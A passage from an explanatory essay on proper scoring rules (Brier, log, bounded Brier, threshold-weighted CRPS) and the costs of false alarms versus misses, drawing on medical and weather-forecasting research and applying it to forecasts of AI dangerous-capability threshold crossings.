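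It could get that number by averaging the users' costs. For a user with action probability c, let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c. These are the costs behind the Brier curve, without its factor of 2. Over the same 20 questions, the average costs per question are:

| User | Action probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 5% | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| Laboratory | 10% | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
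| Regulator | 50% | 0.0750 | 0.0500 |
| Average of the three | | 0.0375 | 0.0500 |

A wins the prize, although the regulator would be better off with B. If three regulators, rather than one, acted at 50%, A's average would rise to 0.0525 and B would win. The ranking depends on which users the tournament counts and how much weight it gives each.

### Proper scores as averages of costs

The Brier score and the log score are averages of this kind too, taken over every action probability from 0% to 100%. The mathematics came from research on school tests. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to let students answer with probabilities, and to score them so that only honest probabilities would maximize their expected marks. For questions with two possible answers, they worked out the condition that any such score must meet. In 1989 the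 statistician Mark Schervish recognized, as Flores and colleagues recount, that the condition describes an average over decisions with different costs. Apart from technical exceptions that don't matter in practice, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the form:

score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × cost(c) dc

Here cost(c) is what a user with action probability c loses by following the forecast, and w(c) ≥ 0 is that user's weight in the score.

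Such a score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a crossing has a 30% chance but says 10%. Users with action probabilities below 10% still act, and those with action probabilities above 30% still wait. Users in between now wait when they should have acted, and a user with action probability c loses 0.30 − c on average. No user gains from the lie, so it can't improve the expected score under any set of weights. If every action probability has some weight, every lie has an expected penalty and the score is strictly proper. Accuracy puts all the weight at 50%, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

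The Brier score gives every action probability the same weight. If the forecast is p, users with an action probability below p act and the others wait, so their average cost is:

No crossing: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

Crossing: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

In both cases: average cost = (p − y)²/2

The Brier score is (p − y)², so it is twice the average loss. The 30% forecast that OpenAI would raise its CBRN rating had a Brier score of 0.49, so its average loss is 0.245. All of that loss comes from users with action probabilities above 30%, who would have waited.

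Papers handle the factor of 2 differently. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses costs of c and 1 − c and doubles the weight. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) doubles the costs, which makes the Brier score equal to the area under the Brier curve. Flores and colleagues leave the 2 out of their main theorem, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. Leaving it out can't change a ranking, but anyone comparing numbers from two papers could be off by that factor.

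### What the log score emphasizes

The log score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), with no extra scaling factor when the losses are c and 1 − c. The weight is 4 at an action probability of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%. This gives equal weight to equal steps in log-odds, so the range from 1% to 2% counts about as much as the range from 50% to 67%. The log score's penalty can be infinite because the weights grow without limit towards 0% and 100%.

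B does better on both scores, though the log scores are nearly tied. The Brier score is 0.086 for B and 0.114 for A, and the log score is 0.324 for B and 0.334 for A. The next table shows how much of each score comes from users in each range of action probabilities.

| Action probability | Brier, A | Brier, B | Log, A | Log, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2% to 20% | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.125 |
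| 20% to 70% | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.196 | 0.112 |
| Above 70% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Total | 0.114 | 0.086 | 0.334 | 0.324 |

A is better for anyone whose action probability is between 2% and 20%, and B is better between 20% and 70%. The second range is nearly three times as wide, so B scores much better when all action probabilities count equally. B's lead almost disappears under the log score, which gives more weight to the lower range, where B's one bad miss counts most against it.

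That lead depends on the 2% chance B gave one of the crossings. At 1%, B's log score would have been 0.359 and A would have won, while B's Brier score would have risen by only 0.001. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the log score for this reason. He thought it unacceptable to assume that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". He is surely right about low-stakes decisions, such as choosing a restaurant. But when the risk is a catastrophe, the difference between 0.1% and 1% can decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile, and then a score that is insensitive to it is the worse choice.

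According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. Two forecasters with A's and B's records could therefore finish further apart on one site than on the other, even if each made the same forecasts on both.

### When the weights decide the ranking

If one forecaster has a lower loss than another at every action probability, that forecaster wins under every proper score, whatever the weights. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case among daily solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017, where the forecasts of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better for every possible user than those of the Korean Space Weather Agency. But when two forecasters' loss curves cross, as those of A and B do at 20%, some proper scores favour the first forecaster and others favour the second. Among the solar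 flare forecasts, the Korean agency's had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but a worse log score (infinite against 0.587).

The effect occurs in real weather forecasts. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) compares automatic forecasts of thunderstorms north of Australia with the official versions, which meteorologists had adjusted by hand. At most action probabilities, the official forecasts were at least as good as the automatic ones. They were better for users who act between 30% and 53%, but worse for those who act between 22% and 29%. Loveday and colleagues attribute the worse results to the meteorologists' habit of keeping many forecasts just below 30%, where the bureau's outlook changes from "thunderstorms possible" to "thunderstorms likely".

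They also simulated forecasts of events whose true chances ranged from 0% to 50% and averaged 12.5%. One forecaster underestimated by always stating half the true chance, and another stated the true chance plus random noise, typically about 10 percentage points. The halved forecasts had a slightly better Brier score, 0.106 against 0.108. But users who act at around 20% were better off with the noisy forecasts, because a halved forecast doesn't reach 20% until the true chance is 40%.

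### Does the Brier score measure usefulness?

The equal weighting started a dispute in medicine. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) objected to researchers recommending tests and prediction models to doctors on the basis of good Brier scores. One team, for example, used the score to choose models that it then recommended for setting doses in fertility treatment.

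Their main example is a surgeon deciding whether to remove a patient's lymph nodes in case a cancer has spread there, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is a fairly mild procedure, while leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence, so the surgeon should act at a low probability, such as 5%. Two tests are available. The sensitive test catches 95% of the cancers but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. The specific test gives a false alarm for only 5% of healthy patients but misses half of the cancers.

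The surgeon should clearly prefer the sensitive test, which has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold, 0.169 against 0.098. But the specific test has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41, if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%. To address the possible objection that no test deserves such certainty, Assel and colleagues repeated the calculation with the actual frequency of cancer after each result. The specific test still had the better score, 0.117 against 0.139.

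The average-of-costs formula explains this result. Out of 100 patients, the sensitive test gives 1 miss and 40 false alarms, and the specific test gives 10 misses and 4 false alarms. The sensitive test is therefore better for anyone whose threshold for acting is below 20%, and the specific test is better for anyone with a higher threshold. If a negative result is scored as a forecast of 0% and a positive result as 100%, four-fifths of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 20%, which no sensible surgeon would use.

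In further examples from the paper, the Brier score ranks operating on no one (0.20) above operating on everyone (0.80), though the first policy would leave every cancer in place. It also ranks a model that underestimates the risk (0.154) above one that overestimates it (0.171), while net benefit at a 5% threshold is higher for the overestimate. The Brier score can also err in the other direction. When 70% of patients have the disease and needless treatment is very harmful, it wrongly ranks the more sensitive of two tests higher.

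Assel and colleagues limit their conclusion to decisions about which test or model to use in practice. They accept that the Brier score is proper and that it measures the general quality of predictions, and they have used it in the early stages of building models. They did not examine versions of the score with different penalties for the two errors.

### The bounded Brier score

Flores and colleagues reply with such a version. They agree that it is wrong to average over action probabilities that no one would use, but they see this as a reason to shorten the range, not to give up averaging. Their bounded Brier score covers only action probabilities between a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

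bounded Brier = [mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

The function clip raises any number below a to a, lowers any number above b to b, and leaves other numbers unchanged. Clipping the forecasts removes differences that would not affect any user whose action probability is between a and b. The second term subtracts the penalty that even a perfect forecaster would get after clipping. With limits of 0% and 100%, clipping has no effect and the formula gives the ordinary Brier score.

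With limits of 5% and 15%, A's forecasts for the four crossings all become 15%, as do the clipped outcomes, so the penalty for these is zero. A's 20% forecasts for five non-crossings also become 15%, while a perfect forecast would become 5%, so each adds 0.15² − 0.05² = 0.02 to A's penalty. A's other forecasts add nothing. B's missed crossing adds 0.95² − 0.85² = 0.18 to B's penalty, and B's false alarm adds 0.02.

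A: (5 × 0.02)/20 ÷ 0.10 = 0.05

B: (0.18 + 0.02)/20 ÷ 0.10 = 0.10

Like the ordinary Brier score, these numbers are twice the average loss, which is 0.025 for A and 0.050 for B. A scores worse than B on the ordinary Brier score and the log score, but has half B's average loss for anyone who acts at a probability between 5% and 15%. Flores and colleagues also define a bounded log score, which gives equal weight to equal steps in log-odds. Over the same range, the average losses under this score are 0.023 for A and 0.050 for B. The choice between Brier and log weights matters much less once the range is narrow.

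To test their reply, Flores and colleagues simulated a million patients for the lymph-node example and used limits of 5% and 20%:

| Policy | Brier score | Bounded Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Use the specific test | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Operate on no one | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

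The bounded score ranks the sensitive test first and operating on no one last, as net benefit does. The two measures differ on whether the specific test is better than operating on everyone. Operating on everyone is better only for people whose threshold for acting is below about 12%, and the range of 5% to 20% includes many whose threshold is higher. The simulation is less convincing for the prediction models. It gives the well-calibrated model a Brier score of 0.17, where Assel and colleagues had calculated 0.139, and the bounded score ranks that model behind a version of it that underestimates risk. That should not happen with a million patients, so the simulation may contain an error. The results for the two tests do not depend on the simulation, because they follow from the tests' rates of misses and false alarms.

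Flores and colleagues then applied the score to real breast cancer data. The drug tamoxifen can prevent the disease, and guidelines recommend it to women whose risk is high enough, but the cut-off varies. An older standard is 1.66%, a US government task force recommends 3%, and other authors use 2%. The team compared four models that predict a woman's risk. Two were standard statistical models, and two used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They tuned one of the XGBoost models to the 2% cut-off during training.

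The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. For action probabilities between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with a bounded Brier score about 18% lower than that of the other three. The bounded log score showed the same reversal, which held under moderate changes to the limits. A doctor deciding about tamoxifen should therefore choose the tuned model, even though it ranks last on the ordinary score. It would be a poor choice for someone who needed a risk of 20% before acting, because its losses rise steeply at higher action probabilities.

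Flores and colleagues accept Assel and colleagues' objection to the ordinary Brier score, and the bounded score addresses it. The two groups still disagree about whether to average at all. Assel and colleagues would calculate net benefit at several action probabilities, and they think this complicates matters only if the ranking changes within the reasonable range. Flores and colleagues want a single number for that case.

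They also argue that averaging costs makes more sense than averaging net benefit. Men considering treatment for prostate cancer, for instance, may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Net benefit gives a correct alarm the same value for all of them, even though the men who dread the side effects gain less from treatment. The Brier costs instead treat an untreated cancer as equally bad for everyone and vary only the burden of treatment. Both methods rank A above B. Between 5% and 15%, the average net benefit is 0.172 for A and 0.144 for B.

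The assumption fits patients better than users of AI forecasts. If a capability crosses the threshold without protections in place, an insurer whose policies limit its payments may lose far less than the public whose safety a regulator must consider. An average that treats these losses as comparable understates the regulator's stake. A scorer can correct for this by giving the regulator more weight, but someone must then estimate how much more.

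Flores and colleagues prove that the bounded Brier score is proper but not strictly proper, because clipping removes the penalty for exaggerating a belief that is already outside the limits. With limits of 5% and 15%, for example, a forecaster who believes 40% can report 99% and get the same score. Within the limits, any departure from an honest forecast has an expected penalty, which improves on net benefit at a single action probability.

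### When the range itself is uncertain

The bounded score treats every action probability inside the limits as equally likely and every one outside them as impossible. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead uses a smooth curve of weights, which can emphasize the most likely action probabilities without ignoring the rest. Flores and colleagues object that experts would have to specify the curve's spread, which is hard to judge.

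A and B show that this problem can occur. Flores and colleagues give the Beta(2, 8) distribution as an example curve, which peaks at 12.5%. A scorer might choose it because 12.5% seems the most likely action probability, and A is much better than B there. But 44% of the curve's weight lies above 20%, so the scorer would unintentionally pick B, whose average loss under the curve is 0.049, compared with 0.061 for A.

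Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, considers a harder case where several curves are plausible and no one can say how likely each is. His method takes the highest curve at each action probability and scales the result down to a fixed total weight. No weight may fall below a set minimum, so the score remains strictly proper.

In his example, one possible group of users acts at probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and another at probabilities spread evenly between 75% and 100%. The total weight is 2, as in the Brier score, and the minimum weight at any probability is 1. The method gives a weight of 1.75 to the first range, 3.5 to the second and 1 to the gap between them. A group's avoidable cost is the cost caused by the forecast's departure from the true probability. Whichever group is the real one, its avoidable cost is at most 1.14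 times the avoidable penalty in the score. The multiplier is 2 with the Brier score's equal weights and 1.33 with a simple average of the two curves.

Sharma's weights have a better guarantee, but they did not produce consistently better forecasts when he trained simple models on artificial data with four different scores. When the models had the right form for the data, the ordinary log score gave the lowest worst-case cost. When they had the wrong form, his weights, the Brier score and the simple average gave nearly identical results, and all three did better than the log score. His method also cannot give this kind of guarantee for a user with one exact action probability. If a company has committed to act at a probability of 20%, a scorer should calculate the cost or the net benefit at that probability.

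When the forecasts already exist, a simpler way to handle uncertainty is to try several ranges of action probabilities and see whether the ranking changes. From 5% to 15%, A's average cost is half of B's. From 5% to 20%, A's is still lower, at 0.031 against 0.050. From 5% to 25%, B's is lower, at 0.050 against 0.0525. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether any relevant decision-maker has an action probability above 20%.

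### Who sets the range, and when

Assel and colleagues admit that the choice of range is subjective, but reply that any medical decision involves such judgements, including the decision to give antibiotics at a 5% risk of infection. Flores and colleagues suggest setting the limits to exclude action probabilities so low that the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, or so high that no patient would want to be that certain before acting.

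In medicine, the patient bears the harm from both needless treatment and missed disease. An AI company bears most of the harm from a needless delay, while a miss may mostly harm other people. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for society, which implies an action probability of 10%. If the company would suffer only a third of the harm from a miss, it would count a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm and act at 25%. A is the better forecaster when scored at 10%, but B is better at 25%. A company can reasonably set the range of action probabilities when it picks forecasters for its own business decisions. When the forecasts are supposed to protect the public, a regulator or another body that counts the harm to outsiders should set the range.

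If a prize or an official ranking depends on the score, the scorer must also fix the range before the outcomes are known. Any range within 2% to 20% makes A the winner, and any range within 20% to 70% makes B the winner, so a scorer who has seen the results can choose the winner and still defend the range as reasonable.

The scorer can fix the range early without announcing it. Keeping the limits secret discourages exaggeration, as it does with a single action probability, so the scorer could record them with a third party before the questions open and publish them after the last forecast is in.

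Sometimes there are good reasons to change the range later. For example, cheaper safeguards would lower the cost of a false alarm, so a company should act at a lower probability. The scorer can then report results for both the new range and the original. If the scorer also publishes every forecast and outcome, an insurer who acts at 3% can calculate the cost at 3% directly instead of relying on someone else's range.

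## Scores that give more weight to high capability levels

The bounded Brier score narrows the range of action probabilities, and a scorer can also narrow the range of capability levels. The CRPS weights all levels equally, but a company with a capability threshold at 80 cares mostly about levels of 80 and above. The obvious way to focus on those levels, scoring only the forecasts for models that turned out to reach them, rewards the wrong forecasters.

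### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it and blame those who gave no warning. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines about such predictions, several of them about economists who predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Three years later, after a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

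If reviewers check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the person who always predicts catastrophe will look best. Someone who believes the probability is moderate must then choose between reporting it honestly and getting a good score. This is the forecaster's dilemma, and a company would create it by reviewing its forecasters only after a model had crossed a threshold.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and how much the random part could vary. A second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, the extremist, knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

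| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution only | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst of the three forecasters, but it has the best score on the highest outcomes. This advantage disappeared when chance played only a small part, so the risk of being misled by such scores is greatest where outcomes are hardest to forecast.

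It also appears in real data. For US inflation from 1985 to 2011, a model whose parameters could change over time forecast the current quarter better than a simpler model, with a CRPS of 0.143 against 0.167. In the 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model scored better, with 0.214 against 0.236. In those quarters, all four models in the comparison also seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

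Forecasters can also exploit more sophisticated rules for choosing which cases to score. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency that will shut down the costlier of two rainfall forecasting systems unless it proves better at forecasting heavy rain, meaning 20 mm or more in an hour. If the agency compares the systems only on hours when heavy rain fell, the costlier system's staff can forecast as if heavy rain were certain. If it compares them on hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, the staff can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the cheaper system's forecast. If it uses only hours when the cheaper system forecast at least 20 mm, that system's developers can prevent any comparison by keeping their forecasts to 19.9 mm or less.

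### Weighting by the outcome

A scorer could instead keep every case and count crossings more heavily, perhaps ten times as much as non-crossings. This also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes a crossing has a 20% chance. With the tenfold weight, the expected Brier penalty for stating p is:

10 × 0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²

The honest 20% brings an expected penalty of 1.31. Stating 71% brings 0.57, the lowest possible value.

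The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proved a general version of this in 2011. Let g be the density of the forecaster's real belief, the curve whose height shows how likely each result is. If the scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the best density to report is:

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

If the weight varies between outcomes, f differs from g and the score is no longer proper. Giving crossings a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0 is the same as reviewing only the crossings, so a forecaster scores best by reporting a 100% chance of a crossing.

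People usually want the tenfold weight for the sound reason that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but they can account for this without making forecasters exaggerate. The tenfold weight pushes the reported probability above 50% whenever the honest one is above 1/11, or about 9%. That threshold is also the action probability of a company that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the company can ask for honest forecasts and act at 9%.

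In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model to forecast wind at 124 British weather stations, using a version of the CRPS that gave strong winds more weight. When winds exceeded a station's 90th percentile, the model's CRPS was 26% better than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But over all cases, its Brier score for whether such winds would occur was 18% worse, because it predicted them far too often.

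### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan's solution was to attach the weight to the capability level instead of the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

In the simplest version, w(z) is 1 for levels above the threshold and 0 below it. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS. The squared difference at each level is a Brier score, which is proper. The weighted sum of these scores is also proper because the weights don't depend on the outcome.

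Suppose the threshold is 80. Forecaster C spreads probability evenly from 40 to 80, and Forecaster D spreads it evenly from 50 to 100. C therefore rules out a crossing, while D gives it a 40% chance.

| Result | CRPS, C | CRPS, D | Threshold-weighted CRPS, C | Threshold-weighted CRPS, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5.83 | 4.67 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 90 | 23.33 | 8.67 | 10 | 5.07 |

When the model scores 70, D has the better CRPS because D's range is centred closer to the result, but C has the better weighted score because C gave no probability to levels above 80. D's penalty of 1.07 is the integral from 80 to 100 of ((100 − z)/50)², the square of the probability D gave to a score above z. When the model scores 90, D does better on both measures. C was certain that the model would not pass 80, so the squared difference between C's forecast and the result is 1 at every level from 80 to 90, giving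 C a penalty of 10.

Wessel and colleagues prove in their wind study that this score equals the ordinary CRPS after every value below the threshold is raised to the threshold, in both the forecast and the result. C's forecast then puts all its probability on 80, and a result of 70 also becomes 80, so the score is 0.

Now add an alarmist who always predicts exactly 90, and suppose that four models score 70 and one scores 90:

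| Forecaster | CRPS for the one crossing | Mean CRPS, all five models | Mean threshold-weighted CRPS, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 23.33 | 9.33 | 2.00 |
| D | 8.67 | 5.47 | 1.87 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 16.00 | 8.00 |

The alarmist looks perfect if we review only the crossing. The weighted score ranks the alarmist last because it also includes the four models that stayed below 80 and penalizes the false alarms about them. It also restored the correct order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, where the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the one who knew only the long-run distribution scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

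### Levels below the threshold

When the weight is 0 below the threshold of 80, the score depends on the total probability a forecaster puts below 80 but not on how they spread it. A forecaster who was certain that every model would score 10 would get the same weighted scores as C, although C's forecasts would be much more useful to a company with another threshold at 60.

A weight that rises gradually softens this. Suppose the weight rises linearly from 0 at a level of 60 to 1 at 80. If the model scores 70, C's penalty is 1.25 and the person who predicted 10 gets 2.5. Taggart used this kind of ramp to compare rainfall forecasts for Sydney. The weight started rising at 35.8 mm a day, which the city exceeds about 12 times a year, and reached its full value at 42.2 mm, which it exceeds about 6 times. A ramp also makes the ranking depend less on the exact threshold, which a committee might later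 move.

A score can also give some weight to every level and more to the levels above the threshold. When the model scores 70 and levels above 80 count double, D still has a better score than C (5.73 against 5.83, where lower is better). If those levels count triple, C has the better score (5.83 against 6.80).

Wessel and colleagues tried both kinds of weight in training their wind models. Training only on winds above the 90th percentile improved the threshold-weighted score by about 1.3% on average, but for one type of model it worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.6%. When they instead trained on the sum of the ordinary CRPS and 20 times the threshold-weighted score, that type of model kept nearly all of the improvement, and its ordinary CRPS worsened by only 1.6%.

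A good weighted score does not guarantee good calibration for extreme events. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that a model can achieve a good score by making its forecasts more precise but less well calibrated. When they changed the training of wind forecasting models to correct this, calibration improved for extreme winds but worsened for ordinary ones.

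### Too few crossings

Until a model crosses the threshold, the weighted score tends to favour the forecaster who gives a crossing the lowest probability. D falls another 1.07 points behind C with each model that scores 70. D gains back 4.93 points when a model scores 90, which makes up for four models that score 70 but not five. A forecaster who rightly gave a crossing a higher probability could therefore trail for years behind one who gave it too little.

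Lerch and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation with samples of 100 outcomes. High outcomes were fairly common in the true distribution, but one forecast gave them too little probability. The other forecast was an equal mixture of the first and the true distribution, so it was better. As the researchers raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the weighted score picked the better forecast less often and the worse one more often. In other simulations, tests based on ordinary scores were often at least as good at detecting the better forecast.

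Weighted scores are seriously limited for dangerous capabilities, where a scorer may have only one or two threshold crossings to work with. The ordinary CRPS measures accuracy across all capability levels, so a scorer should report it alongside the weighted score. If the two scores rank forecasters differently and no model has yet crossed the threshold, the weighted score is weak evidence.

### Forecasts that give a single number

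Many forecasts of test scores are single numbers, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring these. Taggart found one by splitting the squared error into a part for levels below the threshold and a part for levels above it. With x for the forecast, y for the result and a for the threshold, the upper part is:

| Forecast and result | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both above the threshold | (x − y)² |
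| Both below the threshold | 0 |
| Miss (forecast below, result above) | (y − a)² |
| False alarm (forecast above, result below) | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |

In one of Taggart's examples, two simulated systems made 10,000 forecasts each. Their mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, were too close to show which system was better. When only levels above 10 were counted, the errors were 3.53 and 1.36, so the second system was clearly better for anyone interested in high values.

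When squared error is restricted to thresholds above 80, it can penalize a false alarm more than a miss, although a miss is worse for a dangerous capability. A forecast of 75 for a model that scores 85 is a miss and gets a penalty of 25. A forecast of 85 for a model that scores 75 is a false alarm and gets a penalty of 75. This happens because squared error is suited to forecasts of an average, and it penalizes a wrong decision more the further the result is from the decision-maker's own threshold. In both cases, the people who decide wrongly have thresholds between 80 and 85, which are on average 2.5 points from a result of 85 but 7.5 points from a result of 75.

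Taggart's method also works for other kinds of forecast. If the forecast is a median, the penalty is the part of the absolute error that lies above the threshold, which is 5 points for both the miss and the false alarm. If it is a 95th percentile, which the forecaster thinks the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the penalty is 0.95 per point for a miss and 0.05 per point for a false alarm. The miss is then penalized 4.75 and the false alarm 0.25, a ratio of 19 to one. This is the same ratio as for a company with an action probability of 5%.

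### AI weather models and record heat

Meteorologists use these scores to judge whether AI weather models forecast extremes as well as physics-based models do. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI systems with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of 50 slightly different runs. They scored temperature forecasts over land for 2022. For each place, month and hour, they set thresholds between the 90th percentile of past temperatures and the record for 1979 to 2017.

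Three days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS 22% to 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble, depending on the threshold. The other AI system, WeatherGen, was 16% better at the lowest threshold and 20% better for records. At least 39% of the records were hotter than any of the physics-based ensemble's 50 runs had predicted, compared with at most 17% for WeatherNext2. The results for records were less clear when the team judged the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the year's weather, but measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured both AI systems.

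Earlier work had concluded that physics-based models were better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model, HRES, and found that much of the disagreement over which kind is better comes from the choice of score. All four models give a single number for each place and time. HRES generally did best when only the cases in which a record occurred were scored. Under Taggart's version of the squared error, applied to all cases, HRES did worse than every AI model at longer lead times, and Aurora, one of the AI models, was generally the best.

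The two models make opposite errors. For heat records, HRES missed 47% of them and 65% of its alarms were false. Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of its alarms were false. For every 100 heat records, these rates imply the following numbers of alarms:

| Model | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 |

HRES gives about 26 more correct alarms than Aurora and 88 more false ones. If users take the forecasts at face value, HRES is therefore better for anyone who considers a miss more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a probability threshold for acting below 23%. A hospital preparing for a heatwave could easily be in that position, yet it would choose Aurora if it relied on Taggart's squared-error score. Biegert and colleagues warn that this score may not reflect the preferences of users who consider a miss worse than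 a false alarm.

Giving more weight to high levels changes the ranking of models in some comparisons but not in others. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared 32 months of American rain forecasts from a high-resolution physics-based model and an AI model, GraphCast. When the forecasts covered areas of similar size, the physics-based model had the better CRPS at every lead time up to two days, but above the local 99th percentile it was better only at short lead times. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of four models barely changed as the threshold rose to record levels. It recalibrated every model's forecasts before scoring them, so its scores left out the calibration errors that separated HRES from Aurora.

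### One scheme for all the scores

Whether a forecast leads to the right decision depends on two numbers, the capability level z that counts as a crossing and the action probability c. Picture a map with capability levels along one side and action probabilities along the other. Each point on the map is a possible decision-maker, who acts if the forecast gives a result above z a probability greater than c. As before, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Nearly all the scores discussed so far are averages of these costs over some part of the map:

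score = ∫∫ w(z, c) × cost(z, c) dc dz

At a single level, averaging the costs equally over all action probabilities gives half the Brier score. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all levels, so it is twice the total cost over the whole map:

CRPS = 2 ∫∫ cost(z, c) dc dz

The other scores cover less of the map or weight it differently:

| Score | Capability levels | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
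| CRPS | All, equally | All, equally |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Those above the threshold, or with more weight there | All, equally |
| Absolute error of a median | All, equally | 50% |
| Brier score | The threshold | All, equally |
| Log score | The threshold | All, with most weight near 0% and 100% |
| Bounded Brier score | The threshold | A chosen range, equally |
| Net benefit | The threshold | One chosen value |
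| Peirce's score | The threshold | The base rate |
| Accuracy | The threshold | 50% |

Higher is better for the last three scores, whereas lower is better for the cost. On the same set of questions, these scores still rank forecasters from best to worst in the same order as the cost at their point on the map.

The table also shows that absolute error, like accuracy, counts wrong calls, but over all thresholds instead of one. For example, a forecast of 58 for a model that scores 62 has an absolute error of 4 because it is on the wrong side of every possible threshold between 58 and 62. Squared error is the exception to the scheme, because its penalty for a wrong call also depends on how far the result is from the threshold.

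The threshold-weighted CRPS restricts which capability levels count toward the score, but it does not change the weight given to each action probability. At each level above the threshold, a decision-maker who acts at a 5% probability, mainly fearing misses, gets the same weight as one who acts at 95%, mainly fearing false alarms. Giving more weight to high levels therefore does not make misses count more than false alarms.

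Suppose C and D make their usual forecasts for ten models, of which nine score 70 and one scores 90. The threshold-weighted penalties add up to 10 for C and 14.67 for D, so C wins. If the levels above 80 counted a hundred times as much, both totals would be a hundred times as large and C would still win. But a company with an action probability of 5% would have had one miss if it followed C and nine false alarms if it followed D. An action probability of 5% implies that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, so the company should prefer D.

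To reflect the company's view of misses, the scorer also has to narrow the range of action probabilities. One way is to take each forecaster's 95th percentile, 78 for C and 97.5 for D, and apply Taggart's version of the percentile score above 80. C gets a penalty of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for its miss. D gets a penalty of 0.05 × 17.5 for each of its nine false alarms, plus 0.05 × 7.5 because its forecast for the model that scored 90 was 7.5 points too high. D's total is 8.25, so D wins, although the score covers the same capability levels as before.

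## What false alarms and misses cost

The formula C/(C + L) gives the probability at which to act on an AI forecast only if someone can estimate C, the harm of a false alarm, and L, the harm of a miss. The evidence is much better for C than for L.

### What it costs to act

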